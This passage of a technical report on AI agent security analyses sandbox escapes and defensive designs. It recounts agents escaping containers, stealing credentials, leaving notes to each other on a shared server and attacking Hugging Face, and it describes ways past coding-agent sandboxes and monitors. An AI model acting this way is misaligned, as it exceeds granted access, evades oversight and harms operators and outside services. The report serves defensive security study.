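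DNS queries, which look up the address for a site's name, need their own rule because a filter that examines only web connections would miss data sent inside them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that the exempt command in the Claude Code leak described earlier sent data out this way.

### A flaw in the shared kernel

On 19 July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a container through a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the agents noticed that the machine's kernel version was vulnerable and adapted an existing exploit. They gained full control of the underlying machine and moved from there to other connected systems. The container depended on a kernel without known flaws, so prompt patching might have prevented this escape.

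The container belonged to Artifactory, a server that supplied the agents with software packages. OpenAI has since required every workload in its research container service to run in a small virtual machine. That puts another layer between the agents' code and the host, but it wouldn't have stopped this escape if the package server had still shared a kernel with its host. OpenAI also removed the package server from the service.

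Ten days earlier, two agents had separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their test sandbox. When the second one tried to reach the internet from there, OpenAI's network controls refused the connection. The agent then got out by exploiting the package server, as other agents had done the day before. The network controls therefore held after the sandbox failed, but only until the agent exploited a server they let it contact.

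OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The kernel escape happened later, on 19 July, so the account of it comes from OpenAI, which says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings.

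### Files that programs outside the sandbox act on

A coding agent has to write files in its project folder. Other programs on the developer's computer read the same folder from outside the sandbox, and some run what they find there. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) of the security company Pillar report seven ways to get past the sandboxes and command rules of four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Pillar found and reproduced the faults over several months.

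| Agent | Assumption that failed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The copy of Python in the project folder is safe for an editor extension to run | Fixed |
| Cursor | Git, a version-control program, keeps its settings only in a folder with the usual name | Fixed |
| Cursor | Commands that the project sets to run automatically came from the user | Fixed |
| Antigravity | The editor's task settings came from the user | Google accepted the report but lowered its rating |
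| Codex | A command with a harmless name does nothing harmful | Fixed, with a reward for a high-severity bug |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | The agent can't get a privileged local service to act for it | Fixed |
| Antigravity | The list of forbidden operations is complete | Google accepted the report but lowered its rating |

Cohen and colleagues write that in almost every case the agent only had to write something that a trusted program would later run, load or treat as safe. In the first four rows, which are the clearest examples, the agent obeyed the rule to write only inside the project, and a program outside the sandbox then acted on what it had written. Many project files are instructions to other programs, so an agent confined to the project folder could still affect the rest of the computer, contrary to what the designers had assumed.

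The Codex fault resembles the textual path check that Leong tested. Codex approved a command by its name, although the arguments and the project's settings could change what the command did. The fault involving a local service is of an even older kind, which Anderson described in the GCOS mainframe. Docker's background service has high privileges and starts containers at the request of other programs, so an agent that can contact it can use it to do what the sandbox forbids.

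Google lowered the rating of both Antigravity reports because an attack would need social engineering or a user who trusts a repository containing planted instructions. Pillar replied that trusting a poisoned repository is an everyday risk with these agents, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. The need for a user's mistake does make an attack less likely, but it is a weak reason to worry less about a sandbox failure, because developers install a sandbox partly to protect themselves from planted instructions they haven't noticed.

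The vendors' fixes and advisories are good evidence that the faults were real. They don't show how common such faults are, because Pillar chose which products to examine and which findings to publish. Pillar also sells a product that monitors how programs on a developer's computer use files written by agents.

The invoice agent could have the same weakness. Suppose it saves drafts in a folder, and an indexing program on the host opens each new file with administrator rights. That program is part of the trusted computing base, although its developers may not have expected hostile files from an agent. SecureClaw's gateway and executor also act on what the runtime writes, but Ma and Schmid designed them on the assumption that the runtime is hostile.

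Cohen and colleagues recommend asking the user before an agent changes settings that can start a program, and running helper programs under the agent's own restrictions where possible. The second measure is stronger, because a helper with the same restrictions can't do anything the agent couldn't do itself, but it would break any helper that needs wider access.

Anthropic describes another option, which keeps the agent's changes in a separate layer of the file system until someone reviews and applies them. Programs that read only the original files then never act on an unreviewed change. But the reviewer still has to spot one dangerous setting among many ordinary edits, and the evidence on permission prompts gives little reason to expect people to do so reliably.

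### A service that isolated agents share

OpenAI ran each test in its own container, and most runs had no direct route to the internet. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a server that fetched packages and stored copies. Many runs shared a credential for it. This arrangement was unsafe because the server could do more than supply packages, and separate runs could use it to communicate.

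Agents began leaving notes for each other in May 2026. One agent lacked a file it needed for a training task, so it wrote a message to the server asking any agent that had the file to upload it. By the next day, others had found such notes and started adding their own. The shared credential let them write to the server and read what others had written, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw to do this. By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw that made the server contact the internet on their behalf.

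Between 26 June and 4 July, agents in a cybersecurity test had administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and staff traced the activity to the test, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the server became overloaded and stopped responding. OpenAI then took it offline, removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the vulnerable functions. It resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents found a new way to leave messages, using folder names, and reached the internet through a different flaw.

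The repairs had fixed particular faults but left the server able to store text that other runs could read and to make outside requests. A server with only a fixed set of reviewed packages, no write access for agents and no internet connection would have done most of the same job. Somebody would have had to add new packages by hand, and tasks that needed an unlisted package would have failed.

Between 10 and 13 July, agents found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet and used them and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to break in. They ran code on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets and copied four private code repositories. METR counted roughly 700 agents in the attack and about 1,200 on the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking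 incident* (2026).

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the message board as a separate failure from the internet access, because the server's shared storage let information flow between runs that were supposed to stay isolated. The messages also made the agents more dangerous, because each agent no longer had to find every step itself. One agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the rest. A safety estimate that treats a thousand runs as independent attempts would not account for this sharing.

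SecureClaw's reference IDs would limit what agents could pass on through a shared service. An ID from Alice's session doesn't work in Ben's, but her agent could still copy the invoice's summary into a message. The owner of several agents therefore has to check which services they share as well as what each can reach.

### Wrong settings

Antigravity's Seatbelt sandbox permitted everything that its settings didn't forbid. To make that safe, the developers would have had to forbid every dangerous operation in macOS, and Cohen and colleagues found an escape that the settings didn't block. Such a gap causes no trouble until an attacker uses it, whereas most errors in a sandbox that forbids everything by default get noticed because they stop the agent from doing something it needs.

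Owners can also misjudge what a permitted connection allows. Some of OpenAI's training runs could use the web through a cache with central controls. On 26 May, agents in one such run found six Hugging Face users' tokens exposed online and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face. One agent then set up a small web proxy on the site. OpenAI had provided the cache to give agents access to web content, but anyone with a valid token could also publish through it. OpenAI reports no evidence connecting this activity to the attack in July.

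The same problem affects secrecy. If the invoice agent's proxy permits a code-hosting site, an attacker in the runtime can log in to their own account there and post the invoice's summary. The proxy forwards the traffic because the site is permitted. Anthropic therefore advises owners to permit only the sites that the agent needs, and warns that the agent can send data to any permitted site.

File permissions caused another failure on 19 July. Agents had earlier stolen one of the package server's signing keys and left it in a part of the server's storage that anyone could read without logging in. In a separate test run, agents using a different model found the key and used it to create new administrator credentials. From there they gained control of a cluster of servers and obtained credentials for OpenAI's secrets store and build system. An owner who cleans up a compromised machine also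 has to replace every key that was on it, as with a copied approval key in SecureClaw.

Wrong settings are easier to test for than unknown kernel flaws. For example, an owner can try to reach a forbidden site from inside the sandbox. Such tests need repeating, because several harmless-looking changes over days or weeks can add up to a gap. OpenAI recommends having AI agents continuously try to break the rules a system is supposed to enforce. Anderson's caution still applies when the agents fail, but when they succeed, the owner learns what to repair.

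### How often agents try to get out

OpenAI's figures suggest that agents are more likely to probe a sandbox when they can't finish their task as intended. The cybersecurity test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model has solved in OpenAI's tests. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with more room to reason about a task were also more likely to join the board. A sandbox test that uses short runs and solvable tasks may therefore underestimate how often agents will look for a way out.

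Training had made the problem worse. OpenAI found that during one training run, the main model involved had increasingly probed systems outside its tasks. Sometimes this got it past an obstacle and it received credit for completing the task, which encouraged it to probe again.

The agents in the July incident also lacked protections that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models as "operating under reduced safeguards". Afterwards, OpenAI built a test that measures how often models compromise systems outside their task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the software and system prompt from its Codex product could lower this rate by more than 99% compared with a generic research prompt.

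This is a company's early measurement of its own product, and a ratio doesn't show how many attempts would still succeed. As a rough illustration, a hundredfold reduction would turn 700 attacking agents into seven. Those seven might do far less harm, or one of them might find a credential and share it, as happened in July. Better prompts and training reduce how often the sandbox is attacked, but they don't make it stronger.

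### The invoice agent on one machine or several

Suppose the invoice agent's owner runs everything on one server, with the runtime in a container. An attacker who escapes the container and gains full control of the host can read the files and memory of every program on it. That includes the invoice in the protected store, the executor's mail password and the keys for approvals and digests. Reference IDs and request binding no longer help, because the attacker can take the invoice and send email without using either.

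Two policy servers on the same host don't help either, because the attacker can read both halves of every query.

Some escapes give the attacker less than full control. If the trusted components run under separate accounts, code with an ordinary user's permissions can't normally read their memory. The attacker would need a second flaw, such as the Linux one that OpenAI's agents used. If the trusted components run in a separate virtual machine, the attacker also has to get past the hypervisor. Confidential virtual machines are designed to protect a program's memory even from the host.

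The gateway, store, policy engine and executor can run on other machines, with the agent's machine allowed to contact only the services the agent needs. An attacker who escapes the sandbox then finds what the runtime already had: reference IDs, summaries and perhaps some unused approvals. The attacker can submit any request, but the executor checks it as before. Theorem 1 covers this case because it assumes the attacker fully controls the runtime.

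| Guarantee | Everything on one host, which the attacker fully controls | Trusted components on other machines |
|---|---|---|
| No email without an approval | Lost | Holds |
| The full invoice stays hidden | Lost | Holds, but the attacker sees the summary |
| Neither policy server can read a request | Lost if both servers are on that host | Holds as before |
| Logs are reliable | Lost, except for copies kept elsewhere | Holds for logs on the other machines |
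| The agent keeps working | Lost | Lost |

The right-hand column holds only if the agent's machine has no useful credentials, including those that identify the machine itself. Cloud providers and cluster software often issue such credentials automatically. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent obtained a machine's temporary credentials and could read information about that machine, but Hugging Face's systems refused its requests for the cluster's secrets. Another agent used a worker's account to read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to the clusters, and gained an administrator's view of a whole cluster. Both agents had started from a compromised worker, but they got different access because their credentials had different permissions.

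Anthropic recommends keeping credentials in a proxy that runs outside the sandbox and adds them to the agent's outgoing requests. The attacker then can't copy the mail password but may still be able to use it. If the proxy adds the password to every email request, it will send whatever the attacker writes. SecureClaw's executor also keeps the password away from the runtime, but it requires an approval for the exact email before using it.

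Something outside the agent's machine also has to enforce the network rules, because an attacker with full control of the machine can switch off its firewall. In July, OpenAI's network controls could still block network requests from an agent that had taken over its whole virtual machine.

An escape can also do more damage when several users' agents share a machine. If Alice's and Ben's agents run on one host, an attacker who escapes from Alice's sandbox may be able to take over Ben's session. The gateway would then accept the attacker's requests as Ben's, and a rule that lets only Ben's team send invoices would not stop the attacker from sending them. Giving each user a separate virtual machine prevents this unless the hypervisor also fails.

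Ma and Schmid's table of compromised components lists each component's failure separately and has no row for the host. In their experiments, one workstation ran all the trusted components, so compromising that host would compromise all of them at once. Compromising a machine that ran only the runtime would be no worse than the table's entry for the runtime. Someone who copied the experimental setup and relied on the table could wrongly expect one failure to leave the other components intact.

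Separation is hardest for a developer on a laptop, where source code, access keys, cloud credentials and logged-in browser sessions are all on the same machine. Anthropic accepts that such a user needs less protection than a company that handles many customers' data. A virtual machine containing only the project would keep the agent away from most credentials. But the finished files still have to go back to the laptop, where the editor and its extensions will read them outside the virtual machine.

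## Do other designs need to trust less?

None of the other designs works without trusted components, but the components differ from SecureClaw's, and two designs remove the host's software from the trusted computing base (TCB). Designs that label data rely on the program that runs the agent. Monitors that check actions need every action to reach them. Confidential hardware can exclude the cloud operator's software from the TCB, but it relies more heavily on the processor and its firmware. Some designs also let a language model write the rules or judge requests, which adds the model to the TCB, although other designs try to keep it out.

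### Rules that follow the data

SecureClaw hides a protected invoice behind a reference ID. In an information-flow system, the model may handle the data itself, but each piece carries labels that limit what the agent can do with it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which uses two kinds of label. A confidentiality label records who may read the data, and an integrity label records whether it came from a trusted source. Combined data carries the restrictions of all its sources. If Alice and Ben may read an invoice, and Ben and Carol may read a contract, a summary of both may go only to Ben.

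A policy engine checks the labels before each consequential action. Once the model's context includes a stranger's email, FIDES treats whatever the model proposes as possibly influenced by that email. It can then refuse to send anything outside the company, whether or not the model detects a planted instruction.

Applied strictly, such rules stop a lot of legitimate work. In an example from *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026), an agent is asked to add a summary of a paper from the web to a local file, but once it has read the paper, the rules forbid it to add the summary. FIDES reduces the problem by putting untrusted results in variables. The model sees only a variable's name, which it can pass to a tool much as SecureClaw's runtime passes a reference ID. If the next step depends on what the variable contains, a second model with no tools reads it and has to answer in a fixed format,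 such as a date. A planted instruction could still make the date wrong, but a date cannot contain a new command.

CaMeL, another design from 2025, fixes the steps before the agent reads anything untrusted. One model turns the user's task into a program, and a separate model handles untrusted content. An interpreter runs the program and checks before each tool call whether that tool may receive the data. A planted line in the invoice can't add an email to a stranger, because the program has no such step. It might corrupt a value the program uses, such as an address copied from the invoice, and the interpreter's checks then have to catch it.

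Both designs take the security decision away from the model and give it to ordinary software, which people can read and test. That software and its labels then become trusted:

- FIDES's planner program and CaMeL's interpreter keep track of where data came from. An attacker who controls either one can mark a stranger's email as trusted or skip the check. SecureClaw counts that program as part of the runtime and assumes that the attacker may control it.
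- Somebody has to assign the first labels. If an owner marks a shared folder as trusted because employees normally write to it, an instruction that a supplier uploads there arrives with a trusted label.

Costa and colleagues also trust the models, the system messages and the tool descriptions. They assume an adversary who can change the data that tools fetch, but not the agent's program. Their guarantee covers data that the agent passes along, but not everything that someone could infer from its choices. For example, if an agent emails Ben about invoices above $5,000 and Carol about smaller ones, its choice of recipient reveals whether an invoice is above $5,000, even if the email doesn't include the amount.

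With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Without the policy checks, attacks succeeded against every planner Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, so the protection came from the policy engine, not from the way the planner handles data. Hiding and revealing variables did help FIDES complete more tasks. With the policies enforced, it completed 8% more than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1.

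### CaMeL, Progent and SecureClaw on the same tasks

Ma and Schmid ran the released versions of CaMeL and Progent on the AgentDojo tasks they had used for SecureClaw, connecting each through an adapter. Progent checks the name and arguments of every tool call against explicit rules, which a language model can derive from the user's task.

- CaMeL let through none of the 629 attacks. It completed 31.0% of the attacked tasks and 29.9% of the ordinary ones.
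- Progent let through 24 attacks (3.8%). It completed 53.6% of the attacked tasks and 60.8% of the ordinary ones.
- SecureClaw, in the main run described earlier, let through four attacks (0.6%) and completed 56.6% of the attacked tasks and 60.8% of the ordinary ones.

CaMeL's stricter control kept it from completing about half of the ordinary tasks that the other two completed. It is less certain that CaMeL is more secure than SecureClaw, because if the two were equally secure, chance alone would produce a gap of four or more attacks about 12% of the time.

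Hempel and colleagues also ran CaMeL and Progent on AgentDojo, using GPT-4.1 instead of the older gpt-4o-mini. CaMeL again had the fewest successful attacks (0.2%) and completed few ordinary tasks (38.0%). Progent's results were quite different, with 11.5% of attacks succeeding and 78.2% of ordinary tasks completed. Their own system, Kairos, let through 2.7% of attacks and completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks.

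Each team therefore found that its own design had the best balance. The results support the view that CaMeL gives up usefulness for security, but they don't show whether SecureClaw or Kairos is better, because nobody has run the two with the same model and set-up. CaMeL's fixed program is also a poor fit for open-ended work. Hempel and colleagues left it out of a second benchmark, AgentDyn, because the tasks there require an agent to keep planning as it learns more.

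None of these tests gave the attacker control of the program around the model. FIDES and CaMeL depend on that program, so their low attack success rates don't apply if it is compromised. SecureClaw's executor would still reject unapproved actions in that case.

### Monitors at the action boundary

A monitor at the action boundary checks what the agent tries to do, however the agent came to propose it. Faramesh, which matched SecureClaw at blocking attacks on Agent Security Bench, first puts each action into a standard form. In an example from Fatmi, three versions of an email request become identical, even though one lists its fields in a different order and another has an extra space after the message and an empty metadata field. The component that standardizes actions has to be trusted because it determines which differences are unimportant. An extra space is harmless at the end of a greeting,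 but it could change the meaning of a file name or a piece of code.

Fatmi also assumes that the systems carrying out the actions obey Faramesh's decisions. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) sets out what a similar assumption requires in a cloud deployment:

- No agent holds a lasting credential that can change production systems.
- Those systems accept changes only from the broker and from the short-lived sessions it issues.
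- Emergency accounts stay outside the agent's path and have their own authentication and audit.

The cloud platform's access controls have to enforce the second condition, so they are in the TCB. So are the platform's identity provider, the environment the broker runs in, its signing keys, a service that distributes revocation updates and an append-only ledger. This list is longer than Faramesh's, but that doesn't mean the design needs more trust. A Faramesh deployment would also depend on access controls, and its owner can't check them if they aren't listed.

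In Kairos, Hempel and colleagues run the whole agent, unmodified, in a small virtual machine and put the monitor at its edge. The machine has channels for files, the network and the user's instructions. Tool calls and scripts written by the agent cross the edge as the same file and network operations, so the monitor doesn't rely on each tool to cooperate. The owner doesn't have to find every tool that can act on the outside world, but must trust the virtual machine to contain the agent.

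The TCB therefore consists of the isolation layer, the monitor and the host. Hempel and colleagues don't consider escapes from the virtual machine. If all three components are sound, nothing leaves until the monitor releases it, even if the attacker fully controls the agent. If an outside company hosts the model, that company has to receive the agent's context, so the monitor logs the traffic and lets it through, on the assumption that the company isn't helping the attacker. Running the model inside the virtual machine would remove this assumption.

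Kairos can also postpone a decision. Suppose a coding agent, following an online guide, installs a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the project. The script could be a normal part of the set-up or the start of an attack. Kairos holds it in a staging area, where the agent can use it but programs outside can't. If the script tries to send a private key to a stranger, the policy blocks it, and a judge (a language model or a person) discards the script. Staging also delays the escapes from coding agents' sandboxes described earlier, because the editor on the host can't run a file that is still held. Staging prevents those escapes only if the judge recognises the file as dangerous before releasing it.

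Kairos decides whether to allow an action by comparing the values in it with values that arrived from trusted or sensitive sources. An agent that deliberately encodes a password before sending it would defeat this comparison. If an attacker controls the agent, Kairos therefore guarantees that everything passes through the monitor, but not that the monitor's decisions are correct. The benchmark results cover only those decisions, because AgentDojo simulates its tools in memory and Hempel and colleagues replaced the virtual machine's edge with an adapter that passed each simulated call to the monitor.

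*Bounded Agents*, whose limits on delegated authority came up earlier, also uses a monitor that records what the agent has already done. An agent with permission to read confidential documents and to email outsiders could combine the two to leak a document. Muruaga's monitor can forbid that combination within a session. Muruaga tested this by inserting the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so that the result didn't depend on whether a model follows the attacker's instructions. Across AgentDojo's four domains, data theft succeeded in 75–100% of cases without the monitor and in none with it. A separate check that actions fit the declared task reduced successful destruction of data from 38.6% to 4.0%, and manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. As a result of these restrictions, agents completed fewer tasks, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

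The zero result for data theft depends on someone having listed the dangerous combinations. A rule against such a combination could also stop Alice's agent from emailing a confidential invoice to an approver outside the company, even if she wants it sent. Muruaga trusts the company's identity provider and the signed policy, in addition to the services that the earlier proof relied on. Many companies already run such services for their employees and may know how to protect them, but an attacker who takes over the identity provider could affect the agents as well as the staff.

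### Confidential virtual machines and attestation

An ordinary virtual machine protects the host from the program inside it, and a confidential virtual machine also protects the program from the host. The processor and its firmware prevent the host's operating system and hypervisor from accessing the confidential machine's memory and working state. The host still controls when the machine runs, so it can slow or stop it.

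Before sending secrets to such a machine, its owner needs to know what is running there. Attestation provides evidence in three steps:

1. Trusted firmware computes a hash of the machine's initial state, including its kernel and start-up settings.
2. On request, the platform produces a signed report with this hash and a fresh challenge, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
3. The owner's verifier checks the signature and the challenge, and compares the hash with the expected one.

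Attestation identifies the software that started. According to *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), it does not prove that an agent is honest or that the measured software remains uncompromised. A confidential machine running LiteLLM with its database flaw would have produced a valid attestation report. Likewise, a hash can confirm which language model is loaded, but not whether the model will follow a planted instruction.

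Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, use this hardware to avoid trusting the cloud operator. Their system, Omega, assumes that the attacker controls the hypervisor, the host's operating system, the network and the storage. The language model runs on a graphics processor, and confidential virtual machines normally leave that processor's memory exposed to the hypervisor. Omega therefore combines AMD's confidential virtual machines with Nvidia H100 graphics processors, which protect their own memory.

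Giving every agent its own confidential machine would be slow and wasteful. Bodea and colleagues measured start-up times of about 18 seconds, and AMD's hardware supports only about 500 such machines per server. Omega instead puts many agents in one machine, separated by hardware privilege levels. A small monitor runs at the highest level, an orchestrator below it checks the agents' tool calls and messages against policy, and the agents and the model service run at the lowest level. A compromised agent therefore can't simply overwrite the policy check.

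The TCB consists of the confidential hardware and Omega's runtime software. Agents, models and prompts are untrusted until Omega has measured them. After that, Bodea and colleagues assume each component behaves according to its measurement, and they don't try to defend against its later compromise. If an attacker takes over an attested tool a week later, the old measurement gives the owner false confidence. The policy may still limit what agents can do with that tool, but the tool can misuse anything the policy lets them send to it.

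### What survives an escape with Airlock

Airlock assumes that the agent has already escaped its sandbox and controls the kernel of its virtual machine, and that the host may also be malicious and cooperate with the agent. Abdollahi and colleagues put the agent in one confidential virtual machine and the components that enforce the rules in a second, the Airlock machine. Firmware lets the agent's machine share memory only with the Airlock machine, which handles all the agent's files and network connections.

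If the Airlock machine holds, an agent with full control of its own kernel still can't change the policy, read the stored credentials or alter the log. The agent works with fake credentials, and the Airlock machine substitutes the real ones in approved requests. Abdollahi and colleagues also name two residual guarantees, which apply when a main assumption fails:

- **The agent finds a route to the network that avoids the Airlock machine.** It still can't get the user's credentials. It could, however, send out any file it has already read.
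- **An attacker takes over the Airlock machine itself.** The policy and the credentials are lost, and new log entries can't be trusted, but the log up to that point remains intact.

To keep the second promise, the Airlock machine links its records with hashes and sends them to Azure Confidential Ledger, an outside service that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. Each new HTTPS connection waits until the ledger has its record, which added about 3.8 seconds to a typical task. File operations, DNS lookups and unencrypted web requests don't wait, so an attacker could erase the last few seconds of their records. Using an outside ledger addresses a weakness of the logs discussed earlier, which were kept by the same component that made the decisions, but the owner now has to trust the ledger service.

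Most of the code that Airlock has to trust is in the second machine. Abdollahi and colleagues added more than 9,000 lines of code to the trusted firmware and the Airlock machine, which also contains a complete Linux kernel. That is far more code than Anderson's panel thought people could analyse completely. The agent can reach only a narrow part of it, through a file device and a socket device, so reviewers know where to concentrate. But a flaw in the code behind either device could give the agent control of the machine that is supposed to confine it.

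The design has so far been tested for speed and function. No commercial processor with the required Arm feature was available, so the prototype ran on an emulator and on a small board that imitated the feature in software. Without the ledger, tasks took 7% longer on average than when the same software ran in one confidential machine. Abdollahi and colleagues argue that the design's structure makes it secure, but they did not attack it on real hardware.

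Airlock also wouldn't have stopped every step of the OpenAI incident. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude misuse of authorised remote services from their guarantees. If the network policy permits a package server that can contact the internet on an agent's behalf, the agent can still reach the internet through that server, even if its own machine is perfectly isolated.

### Physical access to the hardware

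Omega and Airlock protect against software on the host, but both exclude physical attacks from their threat models, such as attaching equipment to the processor or its memory. This is a serious exception for Omega, because the cloud operator that it excludes from the TCB also controls the building that houses the servers. Customers therefore still have to trust whoever can open them.

An attacker who extracted a key used to sign attestation reports could do more damage than one who read a single machine's memory, because they could sign a false report for software running elsewhere. An owner who believed the report would send secrets to that software. A valid report is therefore stronger evidence when the owner also knows where the machine is and who has access to it. An owner who has only the report depends entirely on the signing key staying secret.

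The exception matters less when Airlock runs on a person's own laptop, because the main adversary there is a program, which can't physically open the machine. A thief or a dishonest repairer still could.

### Models that write or judge the rules

A language model can become part of the TCB in several ways. In Progent, a model may write the rules that ordinary software enforces. In Ma and Schmid's Twin Agent, one model reads untrusted content and passes short hints to a second model, which has the authority to act. In Kairos, a model may judge the actions the policy can't decide.

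Christodorescu and colleagues' earlier objection to a probabilistic TCB applies to each of these, because an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of fooling a model, an attacker with a hundred attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The usual reply is that a model can add protection without the security guarantee depending on it. This is true if the model can only refuse actions that the other checks would permit, because it then can't cause an unauthorised action. Even if an attacker fools it, the system is no less secure than it would be without the model, though a model that refuses too much can stop the agent's work.

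Progent partly follows this principle. While the agent runs, the model may narrow its permissions automatically but needs approval to widen them. The initial rules still matter, because the enforcing software will apply a rule even if the model made it too broad. Somebody can at least read those rules before the agent starts, which isn't possible with decisions a model makes during the task.

Kairos gives its model, the judge, somewhat more power. The judge can't reverse a refusal by the policy or let the agent send anything around the monitor, so Hempel and colleagues place it outside the TCB for confinement. But it can release an action that the policy alone would not have allowed. An owner who wants a guarantee that no unauthorised action goes out must therefore trust the judge on every action the policy leaves undecided. A missing or unreadable answer counts as a refusal, so a crash can't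 release an action, but the judge could still be persuaded to approve one.

Hempel and colleagues removed the judge model and had the monitor refuse everything the policy couldn't decide. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate didn't change beyond the normal variation between runs, but completion of ordinary tasks fell from 85.1% to 42.7%. The explicit policy therefore accounted for the measured security, while the judge let the agent complete more tasks.

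A more persistent attacker succeeded more often. In AutoDojo, a benchmark in which a language model rewrites each attack over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded against Kairos and 52.4% against an agent with no defence. The attacks that got past Kairos targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the judge treated the document's instructions as the user's own. This attacker could see only whether an attempt succeeded, and one who studied the judge could probably exceed 8.8%.

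### Where the trust went

In the table, trust in a party counts as removed if its software can fail without breaking the main guarantee, and as moved if the guarantee now depends on something else.

| Design | What it trusts | What it leaves outside | What survives a compromise | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Interpreter, data rules | Content that tools return | Fixed steps and data rules, if planted text misleads the model that reads it | Moved from the model to software that is easier to check |
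| FIDES | Planner program, labels, policy engine, agent configuration | Data from untrusted sources | Label checks, if planted text misleads the model | Moved from the model to software that is easier to check |
| Progent | Rules and the software that enforces them | Later proposals by the agent | Existing rules, if planted text misleads the agent | Moved to rules that people can read, though a model may write them |
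| Faramesh | Standard form, decision engine, log, systems that carry out actions | The agent's reasoning | Control of actions after the agent falls, but not secrecy inside it | Moved to the decision point and the systems behind it |
| Kairos | Isolation layer, monitor, host | The agent and its model | Control of everything that leaves the virtual machine | Easier to check, with one boundary instead of many tools |
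| Bounded Agents | Identity, policy, enforcement, approval and audit services | Models, sub-agents, tool outputs | Limits on what one compromised sub-agent can affect | Moved to central services |
| Omega | Confidential hardware, Omega's runtime | The cloud operator's software | Secrecy of the agents' data if the host falls | Removed from the operator's software, but not from people with physical access |
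| Airlock | Hardware, firmware, the Airlock machine | The agent's kernel, the host | Earlier log entries if the Airlock machine falls, and credentials if the agent gets around it | Removed from the host's software, and concentrated in the Airlock machine |

These designs fail for different reasons, so owners can combine them. SecureClaw's gateway, store, policy engine and executor could run in their own confidential virtual machine on the same server as the agent. This would stop software that took over the host from reading the invoice and the keys from memory. But a bug in the gateway would still expose every document that passes through it, and attestation would not detect the bug, because it only confirms that the gateway is the one the owner installed.

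## How should bypass conditions be disclosed?

Designers should publish each bypass condition next to the guarantee it limits, before anyone relies on that guarantee. A useful disclosure identifies the component that has to fail, the guarantee that would be lost and the protections that would remain. It also explains how the owner can detect the failure and respond to it.

Security people use the word "disclosure" for several things that call for different timing:

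- An assumption is true of a design from the start. Anyone who controls SecureClaw's executor can send any email, even if every line of code is correct. There is nothing to patch, so the designer can publish this at once.
- A vulnerability is a fault that somebody finds later, such as the database flaw in LiteLLM's gateway. Immediate publication could help attackers, so the finder usually tells the developer first.
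- An incident is a break-in or other harm that has already happened, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The people affected need to hear quickly, even while some facts are missing.

A single weakness can need all of these disclosures in turn. If LiteLLM's users knew from the start that a compromised gateway exposes every credential it manages, they could have listed the keys to replace before anyone found the flaw.

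### Why "non-bypassable" is a conditional claim

Suppose a vendor advertises non-bypassable control over the invoice agent's email. The claim is true if only the executor can reach the mail service. It becomes false when an administrator leaves the mail password on the agent's machine, even though the product has no bug. Unless the owner knows about this condition, they have no reason to look for stray passwords and may give the agent more sensitive work because of the advertisement.

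The number of conditions also matters. SecureClaw's Theorem 1 has two cryptographic premises and six operational ones. If each operational premise had an independent 95% chance of being true in a given deployment, the chance that all six were true would be 0.95^6, or about 74%. The 95% figure is only an illustration, but it leaves a roughly one-in-four chance that at least one premise is false. That is vastly larger than the chance of a forged approval, so a vendor who quotes only the cryptographic bound leaves out nearly all of the risk.

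Ma and Schmid state the condition when they use the term "non-bypassable commit boundary". They argue that checking a tool call's arguments doesn't create one if the runtime can still reach the outside service directly. In their abstract, they attribute this control to "a trusted executor", which is easier to misread because a buyer may take "trusted" as praise.

### SecureClaw's two tables

Ma and Schmid publish one table of assumptions and another of what fails when each component is compromised. The two tables together are an unusually good disclosure for a research design.

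The assumption table groups conditions by the guarantee they support, so an owner who finds a broken condition can see what it affects. An unmarked sensitive field endangers secrecy but leaves the executor's checks intact. A badly wrong clock might let an expired approval through without revealing a document to the runtime. The table lists complete mediation separately for actions and reads because blocking unmediated actions doesn't block unmediated reads. Ma and Schmid also state that they do not assume an honest runtime, successful filtering of planted text, or summaries that perfectly preserve meaning.

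Ma and Schmid have changed one important row of their second table since June 2026, the row on the compromise of a single policy server. In the June version, they wrote that authorisation "can still fail closed" if the executor requires both shares and the other server is honest. They now write that authorisation is "no longer guaranteed". The other six rows have not changed.

The new wording is right, because a malicious server can put a valid tag on a wrongly computed share. The old wording in the June table could have led someone to install two policy servers to make authorisation safer, when they make it weaker. Neither Theorem 5 nor the bypass suite covers a wrongly computed share, so neither could have exposed the mistake.

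Statements about failure therefore need to be maintained like code. Each should have a date and a version, and designers should announce any row that gets worse so that people who relied on the old one can reconsider.

The tables also lack details that an owner needs. Ma and Schmid require "bounded clock drift", but their assumption table doesn't give the bound in seconds, so an owner can't check whether a clock meets it. Their second table omits the host and doesn't show how an owner would notice each failure.

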